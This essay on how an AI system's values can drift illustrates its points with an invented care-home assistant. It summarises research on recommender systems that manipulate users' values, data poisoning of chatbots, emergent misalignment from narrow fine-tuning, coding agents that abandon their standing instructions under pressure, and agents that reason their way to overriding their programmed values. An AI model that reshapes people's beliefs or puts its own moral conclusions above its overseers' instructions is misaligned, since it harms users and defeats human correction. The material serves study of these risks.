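An AI that judges outcomes by people's present values can still have an incentive to influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI system that judges by his present values will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self wanted it. The system has changed Derek's values because his original values favoured a life that would change them.

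Judging an AI by a person's values at each moment can instead reward it for changing those values. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings at each step will convert him. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained for long-term engagement work roughly like this.

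Shorter planning helps in Bob's case, since converting him isn't worthwhile over one or two steps. It fails with clickbait, which is rewarded immediately but loses the user's trust later, because a system that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose values should count and found a weakness in each.

| Values that judge the AI's actions | Main weakness |
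|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Their values at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so persuasion can pay immediately |
| Their values at the start | Can lock those values in, or make the later person miserable |
| The values they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their values, and can still reward influence |
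| Their values at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of those values unchanged | Often allows only doing nothing |
| Their values now, looking one step ahead | Can reward quick tricks, and makes the system less capable |
| One set of values that the designer considers correct | Someone has to justify the choice, and it can still reward influence |
| Every set of values they could come to have, with inaction unless all accept the plan | May also allow only doing nothing |

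The last option is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The AI may influence a person only if every version of that person would find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Teaching a willing carer to recognise pain in people who can't speak might pass this test. Persuading her that comfort matters more than honesty would fail if her present self objects. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions depend on this baseline, but it isn't obvious what "doing nothing" means for a tablet that is on all day. Their examples are also very simple, with values that the AI knows exactly. The examples prove that each approach can fail, but they give little evidence of how often it would.

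Judging by a person's starting values can lead to lock-in, a state in which views stop changing because people and AI systems keep confirming them. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his values. It will keep him believing in them, and if he stops, it will bring him back. Regular retraining may not help, because Bob will tell the developer each time that he likes conspiracy theories.

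In the two-way model, lock-in can happen even if the agent has no plan. If the carers have no independent pull toward a particular weight, any weight on which they and the assistant agree will persist, so retraining at 0.76 gives 0.76 again. How well the agreed weight withstands a change in the carers' views depends on the learning rate, r. Suppose the carers' own reflection takes them from 0.76 to 0.90 in a single step. With r = 0.1, the assistant mostly follows and they meet at 0.87. With r = 0.01, the assistant draws them back to 0.80, undoing most of their change of mind.

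### Agents that learn from each other

A care company might run assistants in 50 homes and let each learn from the others' choices as well as from the carers'. A research group at the University of Waterloo proposed something similar as a way to make AI systems reliably moral. In Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues' *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks* (2018), the agents first train on human data. Once in use, each agent broadcasts what it did and in what situation, and the others treat this as a new example to learn from. In the simplest version, each agent's value changes continuously:

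rate of change = −sum over the other agents of (trust in that agent × difference between own value and theirs)

An earlier theorem guarantees that the agents will eventually agree if they communicate often enough. Shaw and colleagues also expect the agreement to fall within the range of human moral principles, because the agents learn directly from people, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

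Suppose three assistants start by giving honesty weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and trust each other equally. If they learn only from each other, they will settle at 0.6, whatever any carer thinks. If they also learn from a carer whose weight is 0.8 and never changes, all three will end at 0.8. If she learns from them as much as they do from her, all four will settle at 0.65. The assistants end up agreeing in each case, so their agreement isn't evidence that they have learned from her.

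Shaw and colleagues' expectation has some merit. Repeated averaging can't take a single number outside the range where it started, so agents that all start between the lowest and highest human views will stay there. But a point within the range may still match nobody's view, as the average of the two towns did. Averaging also no longer keeps the agents within the range if each misreads the others by 0.02 in the same direction, because they then drift together, as the carers and the assistant did.

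Shaw and colleagues knew that complete agreement could be undesirable, since different communities may need different principles. They therefore have each agent use Bayes' rule to raise its trust in agents that do what it considers moral and lower its trust in those that don't. This allows separate groups to form, but it could also shut out correction. Suppose an assistant thinks a carer is equally likely to be moral or immoral, and believes that a moral person would lie to Mrs Hale 10% of the time and an immoral one 70% of the time. After the carer tells one comforting lie, the assistant's trust in her falls from 0.5 to 0.125. After two it is 0.02, and the assistant has almost stopped learning from her, even if her judgement is better than its own and could have corrected it.

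The Waterloo proposal described a system but left building it to future work. A later simulation put AI agents with different values into repeated contact, though it didn't retrain them. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), Atif, Saha and Choudhury used three language models to play about 1,200 people drawn from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a high, medium or low position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. In about 4,000 conversations, which averaged some 15 turns, pairs from different cultures debated matters such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers. After each conversation, the software added a summary to the persona's memory, including any change of stance.

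Only 2 to 7% of the personas drifted over repeated conversations, yet the simulated population ended up with a different mix of values from the real one. Moderate positions tended to collapse towards traditional and survival values, and several combinations that are rare in the survey became much more common.

More than half of the personas in the study failed to express their assigned values from the outset. In a population of 1,200, that is over 600 personas, compared with at most about 84 that drifted. Most of the distortion therefore probably came from the language models' own tendencies, although the conversations may have added to it. This means the study doesn't support the conclusion that a little drift in each agent adds up to a large change in a society. Removing demographic details from the personas' descriptions made some models more faithful to the assigned values, and personas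 with a persuasive style were more often unfaithful.

The study shows how much a measurement of drift depends on its starting point. A developer who took each persona's first conversation as the reference would have found a fairly stable society and missed the hundreds of members who never held the values they were supposed to represent. No people took part in the conversations, so the study can't show how far AI systems move human views.

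## Unrepresentative, hostile or narrow observations

Even an assistant that influences nobody learns only from the choices recorded in its log. The stability argument assumes that those choices are representative and that learning from new ones doesn't erase what the assistant learned before.

### Whose choices reach the log

Suppose a care home has four wards, and residents on each ward refuse 100 showers over a winter (all figures are invented). On three of the wards, carers have time to come back later, and on each of these they give only 10 of the 100 showers despite the refusal. Ward D has two vacant posts, and its carers give 60. Across the home, carers give 90 of the 400 refused showers, or 22.5%.

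The home installed the tablets on Ward D first, so half of the cases the assistant could learn from come from there. In 200 such cases, carers go ahead with 60 + 10 = 70, or 35%. Suppose carers log every shower they give but only half of those they put off, because a postponed shower becomes the next shift's job. The log then contains 70 showers given and 65 put off. Going ahead is now the more common choice in the log, at 52%, so an assistant that ranks the most common choice first will recommend it on every ward, and more entries of the same kind will not correct this.

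The standard remedy is to weight each entry by the number of cases it represents. Ward D has a quarter of the refusals but supplies half of the cases, so its entries get a weight of 0.5 and the other wards' entries get 1.5. Postponed showers then count double. This brings the average back to 22.5%, but it makes the average noisier, because a few entries now count for a lot:

effective number of entries = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

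The 135 weighted entries carry only as much information as about 86 equally weighted ones. The loss is greater when a group is rarer among the entries. If the night shift handles a third of all refusals but supplies 2% of the entries, each of its entries gets a weight of about 17. At a learning rate of 0.1, one such entry would move the assistant by 1.7 times the gap between its view and the night nurse's, well past the nurse's view. To prevent this, the developer would have to lower the learning rate for everybody, which also slows the correction of errors in the starting values.

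She also needs facts that the log doesn't contain, such as how many postponed showers went unlogged. Weighting can't account for people who have no entries, such as residents who stopped refusing because it made no difference. The 22.5% figure still reflects only what the staff do, since weighting reduces the effect of Ward D's haste without removing it.

### Tay and its users

Some people set out to distort what a system learns. The best-known case is Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft unveiled on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Twitter users got Tay to post racist, sexist and xenophobic abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. By Friday, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says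 It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

It is unclear how much Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users, though people often cite it as an AI that learned bad values from bad company. Microsoft built Tay for research on "conversational training" and claimed on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". But the same sentence mentioned a more personalised experience, so "smarter" might mean only that Tay remembered things about each user. Tay also reportedly repeated what users told it to say, and a chatbot can post abuse that way without learning anything. Only a lasting change in how Tay evaluated what to say would count as value drift, and Tay wasn't online long enough for anyone to establish whether such a change occurred.

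Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* describes how commentators compared Tay with XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot released in China in 2014. Millions of young people confided in XiaoIce, and some of the press called it kinder. The difference fits the idea that a chatbot reflects its users, but the two systems also differed in language and platform, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the users.

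Later systems provide better evidence that hostile feedback can have lasting effects. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's feedback can change a language model's answers to all users without noticeably lowering its scores on general tests.

A developer can reduce the effect of hostile entries by lowering the learning rate, capping how far one entry moves the assistant, or screening out suspicious entries. In the one-number model, suppose the assistant's weight on honesty is correctly 0.8 when 20 hostile entries in a row give a signal of 0. The same defences affect an assistant that starts with a bad weight of 0.1 and sees only honest carers whose signal is 0.8.

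| Defence | Good start: weight after 20 hostile entries | Bad start: honest entries needed to reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None (learning rate 0.1) | 0.10 | 19 |
| Learning rate of 0.01 | 0.65 | 194 |
| No entry may move the weight by more than 0.005 | 0.70 | 120 |
| Ignore entries more than 0.5 from the current weight | 0.80 | Never |

Screening entries against the assistant's own values completely protects an assistant that starts with good values, but one that starts at 0.1 never improves, because it rejects every honest carer as an attacker. The developer could instead screen by an outside standard, such as whether the entry came from a verified member of staff. This would have kept out Twitter's trolls, but not a verified carer who means harm.

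An attacker can also adapt, for example by sending entries that fall just inside the cut-off. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies guarantees that hold against such attackers. One of its tests used a simple model that learns from ratings of how helpful and correct an AI's answers are, which is far from a guarantee for a large language model that learns from a whole workforce.

### How new learning erases old

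Accurate, honest entries about one subject can damage the assistant's values on another. Suppose the assistant calculates its weight on respecting refusals as s + u and its weight on honesty as s + v, where the shared part, s, is a general concern for residents' feelings. If s starts at 0.5 and u and v both start at 0.3, both weights start at 0.8.

During a month of winter flu, the log then fills with forced showers, which imply a weight of only 0.2 on respecting refusals. Each gradient step changes s and u equally, so by the time the assistant fits the log, both have fallen by 0.3. The weight on honesty is now 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, although no entry concerned honesty.

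Large networks share parameters among far more tasks than this. Training on a new task can wipe out abilities that a network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much forgetting two training methods cause. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that someone else supplies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for the ones that succeed.

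The researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, then tested them on unrelated tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning learned the new task and kept nearly all their earlier abilities. Those trained with supervised fine-tuning made similar progress on the new task but lost much more of what they could do before, especially after training on mathematics.

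The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's old and new answers on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in how much a small network forgot about recognising clothes when it learned to tell odd digits from even ones, and for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. The size of the change in the small network's parameters accounted for only 34 to 58%, depending on the measure.

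An invented example shows why the two methods differ. An assistant answers Mrs Hale's question about her husband with one warm reply 60% of the time, another warm reply 30% of the time and a cold reply 10% of the time. The developer wants only warm replies. If the developer rewards warmth, the cold reply disappears and the two warm replies keep their relative proportions, rising to 67% and 33%. If the assistant instead imitates a carer who always uses the second warm reply, it gives that reply 100% of the time. Both methods remove the cold reply, but the new behaviour diverges from the old by log(1/0.9) = 0.1 with reward and log(1/0.3) = 1.2 with imitation.

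Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning ends at the successful behaviour closest to the original in this sense. The answers a model learns from matter more than whether the method is called supervised or reinforcement learning. When the researchers gave the small network supervised examples chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that Llama and Qwen models forgot less with reinforcement learning, and attributed this to training on the model's own answers.

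Both teams mostly measured skills, such as general knowledge and following instructions, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to values. Shenfeld and colleagues also don't know why a larger divergence causes more forgetting, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. If it does, that is a problem for the stability argument, because an agent that copies what people do is learning from someone else's answers, the method that causes more forgetting.

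The care home could instead have the assistant choose first, out of the carers' sight, and reward it when its choice matches the carer's. But a reward can only strengthen what the assistant already does. If a badly trained assistant recommends waiting on one morning in 1,000, about 1,000 mornings will pass before it can be rewarded for waiting, whereas an imitator could start to learn from the first carer who waits.

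### Narrow training, broad change

Narrow training can also make a model behave badly in ways that none of its examples showed, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

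Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical, legal and financial advice. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that the reported rates depend heavily on the scoring. Most studies have another language model judge each answer, and count a coherent answer as misaligned if its score is below a threshold. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different threshold rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

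They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. Some misaligned answers that seem to show a model becoming malicious may therefore come from catastrophic forgetting, in which unusual training of any kind weakens the model's earlier safety training.

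*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 13 training sets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate differed widely in how they misbehaved, which a single rate would hide. Training models on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect, so the prompts weren't the cause.

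Nadaf favours the explanation that a model takes bad examples as evidence about the kind of person whose writing it is continuing. He had a Qwen model read the same text twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. When he blocked that pattern during narrow fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the reckless pattern to a model with no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

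This is strong evidence that the pattern matters in that model, but he tested no other models, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. His results also cast some doubt on the security-course comparison. When he fine-tuned the model on each version of the flawed code, the course version led to slightly more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0%) than the plain one (1.8 to 5.2%).

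Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a model trained on harmful data takes on a bad character. They used the model's internal activity before that training to measure how similar 822 prompts were to the harmful data. Prompts more similar to the data tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content cut the effect by 52.5% on average. When they simply told a model to play an evil character, its answers showed no such link with distance.

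Both accounts trace the spread to something already in the model before the harmful training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise predicted models' alignment scores from their earlier internal activity in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled, because each explanation rests on different models, data and training methods.

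In most of these experiments, every training example was harmful or at least strange, whereas even Ward D's log contains many ordinary, decent choices. A milder effect is still possible, and if Li and colleagues are right, it would appear first in decisions that resemble the logged ones. For example, after learning from a winter of forced showers, the assistant might start overriding refusals of meals long before it became less honest about a scan result.

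### What it costs to hold a model in place

To protect values that the new data don't mention, a developer can mix in old examples, which is called rehearsal, or penalise distance from the original model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared several such methods in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers in one of four fields: code, law, medicine or security. The table averages their results over the four fields.

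| Training | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Misaligned answers in the field it trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers only | 0.4% | 4% |
| Harmful answers, no protection | 18.8% | 36% |
| Penalty on changes in the model's outputs | 1.6% | 19% |
| Penalty on changes in its internal activity | 18.8% | 36% |
| 5% random rehearsal | 2.2% | 36% |
| 5% selected rehearsal | 1.0% | 36% |

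The last column shows whether the model could still learn the narrow task. This matters even though the task here was giving harmful advice, because the same protection would apply to a useful lesson. The output penalty nearly halved learning of the narrow task, while rehearsal left it intact.

Two harmless tasks showed the penalty's drawback more clearly. In one, the model had to do algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30 to 38% of these problems, but with the output penalty it solved at most 1%. The penalty did no harm on the other task, which was answering questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew. So the penalty let the model learn something new but kept it from reversing something it had already learned. Most of these results come from single runs at one penalty strength,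 and a weaker penalty might have let the model learn more.

An assistant with a bad starting value is in the same position as the model with the swapped operators. In the one-number model, an anchor of strength 0.05 at a good starting value of 0.8 limits the damage from the 20 hostile entries, leaving the weight at 0.29 instead of 0.10. An anchor of the same strength at a bad starting value of 0.1 holds the weight at 0.57, as in the earlier example.

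Rehearsal has a milder version of the same cost. If a share f of the training examples repeats the old value a0 and the rest carry the new signal h, the assistant settles at:

a = (1 − f) × h + f × a0

A weight that starts badly at 0.1 and gets a signal of 0.8 ends at 0.77 with 5% rehearsal and at 0.45 with 50%. Rehearsing old examples on other subjects wouldn't hold it back. In the shared-parameter example, rehearsing honesty alone would keep the honesty weight at 0.8 and let the refusal weight move freely. But someone has to decide which subjects to rehearse. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples to which a well-behaved model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, so rehearsal could also preserve the well-behaved model's moral mistakes.

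The developer also has to choose what kind of distance to penalise. Kaczér and colleagues' penalty on internal activity had almost no effect, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that parameter changes predicted forgetting poorly. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining only the parameters or only the internal activity leaves the other free to drift, and recommends constraining both. Even a small distance may be unsafe. Research cited in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* found that safe behaviour can survive parameter changes up to a point and then collapse abruptly, and that ten hostile examples can be enough to undo it.

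*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes anchoring a model to its earlier versions instead of its original one. This gives people more room to correct a bad start, because the reference moves with the model. But it limits only how fast the model changes, so an assistant that stays within 0.01 of the previous month's version can still move by 0.6 in five years.

### Drift within one long task

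An assistant's choices can also change during a single session while its parameters stay the same, because a language model's output depends on everything in its context, including its instructions, the messages so far and its own earlier replies. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), three coding agents each worked through 12 programming requests under a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the other value. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

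In one test, the agents had instructions to put speed before security by skipping a repeated login check. When the code contained comments about security risks, GPT-5 mini broke this instruction more and more often, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. It rarely broke the opposite instruction, to put security before speed, when the comments favored speed. Haiku 4.5 hardly drifted in this test, but under pressure it abandoned instructions to put convenience before security, or the usefulness of data before privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 was more likely to drift away from privacy. The programs were small and the researchers forced a choice between two options, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary programming work.

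Whether this counts as value drift depends on which values it is measured against. GPT-5 mini moved away from its instruction but towards values that many people would approve of and that its training had apparently made strong. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a starker case, a simulated emergency room where the instruction was to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. An agent with a perfect score for resisting drift there would be further from most people's moral views than one that gave in.

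In the main experiment, an agent trading simulated shares had to maximise profit while messages urged it to favour companies with low emissions. The newer models kept to the goal almost perfectly over 30 steps. But when they took over from an older model that had already drifted from the goal, several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. A care-home assistant that starts each shift by reading the previous shift's notes could repeat a lapse in the same way.

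Drift of this kind may be limited. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that the gap between a model and a reference model in long conversations fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing with every turn. In its model, reminders help correct drift. The care home could repeat the assistant's instructions every hour, though this would also restore any bad instructions. It could instead start a fresh session each morning, but the assistant would then lose anything useful it had picked up, such as that Mrs Hale's daughter is visiting at noon.

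A fresh session removes the drift only if the software hasn't already trained on the old session. If the assistant's recommendations late in a long shift influence the carers, and the log records their choices, online learning can build that drift into the parameters the next session starts with.

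## The agent's own moral reasoning as a source of change

In every case so far, something in the assistant's data or its current session changed its values. An assistant that can reason about its values could also revise them when no new data comes in. The seventh condition of the stability argument rules this out, because otherwise human choices would be only one influence on the values the assistant ends up with.

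An extra term in the one-number model gives an idea of how much this can matter. Let z be the weight that the assistant's reasoning recommends, and q the strength with which reasoning pulls it there:

new a = a + r(h − a) + q(z − a)

With no anchor, a settles at (r h + q z)/(r + q). Suppose a is the weight the assistant gives to the suffering of wild animals. The weight implied by its carers' choices, h, is 0.1, and the weight its own reasoning leads it towards, z, is 0.9. At r = 0.1 and q = 0.02, a settles at 0.23. If the assistant reasons ten times as much between observations, so that q is 0.2, a settles at 0.63. But if its reasoning also led it towards 0.1, a would settle at 0.1 however much it reasoned.

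### An agent that can rewrite its evaluation

Most AI designs use reasoning only to work out how to reach a goal. In *Free agents*, Campolo sketches an agent that also reasons about which goals to have. It has three parts. The first is a world model, a map of possible states of the world with arrows for the actions that lead from one to another. The second is an evaluation, which gives each state a number. The designer picks the initial numbers, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher ones.

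The third part is a set of mental actions, which work on a private workspace instead of the outside world. The agent can copy information into the workspace, change it, compare it with something it stored earlier, and save the result. It learns to use these actions by trying them, as it learns everything else, and keeps using them because they help it get what it values. Sometimes it stops acting on the outside world and only reasons, which can change the numbers in the evaluation.

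Suppose the assistant gives 5 points to Mrs Hale being calm because she believes her husband is on his way, and 2 to her grieving because she knows he is dead. It therefore recommends the lie. It then notices that it takes 4 points off when a doctor keeps a resident without dementia calm by hiding her scan result. It finds nothing that justifies treating the two women differently, so it takes 4 points off Mrs Hale's calm state too, which leaves 1. It now recommends telling her the truth, though no carer has done anything new. Consistency alone didn't require this change, since the assistant could equally have stopped taking points off for the hidden scan result.

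An agent can also reach a conclusion about value without acting on it. To address this, Campolo imagines a robot whose programmers have given it rules for acting and the belief that yellow is the most important colour. At first the belief doesn't affect what the robot does. But a monitoring mechanism checks for conflicts between the robot's actions and its beliefs about value. When it finds one, it saves an action that fits the belief better, makes the robot take that action the next time the situation comes up, and overwrites the old rule. The robot then chooses yellow shoes over red ones. In a free agent, the beliefs would come from its own reasoning instead of from programmers.

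Campolo concedes that an agent with this mechanism built in isn't completely free, but thinks it could still arrive at values its designers didn't foresee. He also expects the result to depend on the environment. In one where simple rules always work, an agent would gain nothing by learning to reason, so it would keep its first evaluation.

### From competing forces to a preferred one

A mechanism makes the robot follow its beliefs. In April 2026 Campolo described how an agent might come to want its reasoning to control its actions. He starts with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a wanton in 1971, a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on. Several forces, such as habits and emotions, act on the wanton at once. Each gives every available action a score, and the wanton takes the action with the highest total.

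| Force | Go ahead with the shower | Come back later |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 3 | 0 |
| Reluctance to upset Mrs Hale | 0 | 1 |
| What seems worth doing, after reasoning | 0 | 3.5 |
| Total | 3 | 4.5 |

With these invented scores, the assistant recommends coming back later. Without the reasoning, the totals would be 3 and 1, and it would recommend going ahead. Removing either of the other forces would not change the recommendation, so by Campolo's definition, reasoning is the main cause of this choice.

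He argues that a wanton that reasons well about many things will eventually reason about itself. It will notice that several forces move it and that one of them depends on how it reasons, and it will ask whether its sense of what is worth doing could be wrong. He describes two routes from there. On the first, the agent decides it is better to be guided by reliable ways of working out what is worth doing than by unreliable ones. A habit that pushes the same way whatever the facts are is much like unreliable reasoning, so the agent prefers not to be ruled by it.

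The second route starts from the idea that extreme suffering may be bad in itself, no matter who suffers. If some things are good or bad in themselves, it is worth finding out which, and if nothing is, it hardly matters how the agent chooses. The agent therefore comes to prefer that its reasoning prevail, so it is no longer a wanton.

Campolo expects these steps to seem sensible to an agent that has learned to reason on other problems, though he has no formal model of that reasoning yet. He doesn't claim that an agent would contradict itself by choosing differently. He also acknowledges that his essay assumes, without arguing for it, that agents of this kind, once they know enough and have reasoned long enough, agree that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing.

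The first route works without that assumption. An assistant convinced that punctual showers matter most could follow the same steps and decide that its conviction should overrule its reluctance to upset Mrs Hale. On this account, an agent comes to act on its reasoning more consistently, which is good only if its conclusions are good. It may also learn to overrule whatever sympathy it picked up from human data.

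Campolo has argued for the assumption elsewhere, using a thought experiment. You learn that you will suffer badly unless you push a button, and you push it. Then you learn that a stranger will suffer unless you push it, and that you will feel neither guilt nor satisfaction whatever you do. If you still push the button, he thinks you are using the same kind of reasoning in both cases, and that a rational machine could reproduce it. He accepts that this proves nothing. Readers can imagine feeling no empathy at the time, but they answer after a lifetime of having felt it. The argument is also about conscious agents that can feel good or bad, and the care-home assistant may not be one.

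### What would keep the reasoning close to ours

The assistant's reasoning starts from the human data and human biases described earlier. It uses moral concepts from people's writing, such as cruelty and consent, and many examples of what people count as a good reason. Reasoning might even bring the assistant closer to people's reflective views than observation does, because the assistant can consider whether carers who go ahead with a shower are merely in a hurry.

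Campolo adds that some values would not fit with the rest of what an agent believes. He imagines a robot with a brain much like ours, human feelings and an ordinary school education. Nobody would expect it to care only about cuddling elephants, because nothing else in its mind would support such a goal. An engineer would have to override most of its brain to give it that goal. This is a good reason to think that an agent very like us is unlikely to have very strange values. The argument is weaker for an agent that has learned from our texts but doesn't share our feelings.

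He also cites the philosopher Michael Huemer's argument that moral change has not been a random walk. Over time, societies have moved towards treating people as equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence. If separate societies reasoned their way to the same views, an artificial agent might too. A commenter on *Free agents* doubted that the trend supports this argument. The commenter said that we call the trend progress because it led to our values, and that people in a more oppressive world might equally celebrate their growing loyalty to family and nation. Countries also influence each other, the commenter added, so there are few independent cases, and they may have copied liberal societies because those were rich. Campolo replied that in our world few ethicists deny moral progress on the grounds that we haven't become more patriotic. But we would expect that whether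 ethicists had found the truth or had grown up with the same values as everyone else.

### A pond in the garden

Now suppose the manager asks the assistant whether to dig a pond in the care home's garden. The residents would enjoy it. The assistant, which has been reasoning about suffering, thinks as follows:

1. Mrs Hale's pain is bad, and it would be just as bad if a stranger felt it.
2. A dog's pain is bad too.
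3. Pain is bad because of how it feels, so it doesn't matter whether the animal is attractive or useful.
4. It doesn't matter either whether a person or a disease caused the pain.
5. Most frogs die as tadpoles, and some of those deaths probably hurt.
6. So a pond that fills with tadpoles every spring may do more harm than good.

Many carers would accept the first few steps, and hardly any would accept the last. Some invented numbers show what the conclusion depends on. Let 30 residents each gain 10 units of pleasure a year from the pond, and let 1,000 tadpoles die in it. If w is the harm the assistant counts for each death, the pond is worth:

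30 × 10 − 1,000 × w = 300 − 1,000w

The pond is worth 10 at w = 0.29, so the assistant recommends it, but at w = 0.31 it is worth −10 and the assistant advises against it. Two assistants that almost agree about tadpoles therefore give opposite advice. For a meadow where a million insects die each year, a w of only 0.0004 is enough to outweigh the residents' pleasure, so an assistant that follows the principle consistently might recommend paving over the meadow.

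People can avoid the conclusion at several points. They may think that we owe more to animals we keep than to wild ones, and so reject the fourth step as a guide to action. They may say that the sum leaves out whatever the surviving frogs enjoy. Or they may be surer that ponds are fine than they are of any general principle about pain, and so decide that one of the steps must be wrong. An assistant that treats every likely step as settled will end up far too confident in the conclusion. If it finds each of the five premises 90% likely, and the premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 59%.

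The example is unusual, but people have already followed parts of this argument. When a commenter worried that an AI reasoning from slightly wrong starting values would very probably reach moral conclusions we would reject, Campolo replied with his example of wild snakes and insects. He asked whether someone who lost all empathy would stop caring about them, and thought they would find it harder to care but would not stop completely. If he is right, an agent without our instincts could still share some of our concerns. But most people don't care about these animals enough to give up ponds, so the case also shows how reasoning can lead an agent from views that nearly everyone holds to one that few do.

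Whether small differences grow or shrink can be put in one number. If each round of reasoning multiplies the difference between two agents by g, then:

difference after n rounds = starting difference × gⁿ

If two agents' values start 0.01 apart and each round multiplies the difference by g, then after ten rounds the difference is 0.001 at g = 0.8 and 0.58 at g = 1.5. If both agents also observe the same people after each round, at learning rate r, each round multiplies the difference by g × (1 − r) instead. With r = 0.1, observation is enough to make the difference shrink at g = 1.05, but not at g = 1.5.

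Campolo has proposed experiments that would help estimate something like g. Researchers would give free agents different starting biases, put them in different environments and see how far they came to agree. He said in the comments that nobody had run these experiments. One commenter replied that humanity had already run this experiment on itself. The Golden Rule turns up often, but people still disagree a lot and go to war over minor differences, even though they share an evolved psychology that artificial agents may lack.

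### Does the starting evaluation decide the result?

The commenter who questioned the moral trend also thought that the initial evaluation was central and that Campolo paid it too little attention, presumably because Campolo expected all agents to end up with similar values. People have a lot in common that an AI may not share, so human agreement is poor evidence about what other reasoners would conclude. The commenter's test case was whether a society made up entirely of intelligent sociopaths would become more liberal over time. The stories of manipulative sociopaths mentioned earlier suggest that it might not.

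Campolo answered that he expected some convergence but didn't know how much, or for which environments and starting conditions. The more convergence he sees in experiments, the less the initial evaluation will interest him. For now he considers that evaluation a useful tool, because language models can already give sentences flawed but usable moral scores. He didn't address the sociopaths, who are the harder problem for his view. They can reason and they know what others value, but they seem to lack a link between that knowledge and their own goals. His robot has that link only because an engineer put it there.

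Another commenter asked how the agent was supposed to recognise evidence about morality. The simple model gives each state one number and cannot represent doubt about that number. The commenter wanted the agent to hold several possible evaluations with probabilities, much as Dewey's value learner does, and to act cautiously while it was unsure. Campolo replied that the model was only indicative and that real agents would be more complex. He intends a free agent to become morally uncertain by applying what it has learned about reasoning under uncertainty to its own values. The pond case is a good reason to include that doubt in the design from the start, because most of the harm there comes from the assistant's overconfidence in its premises.

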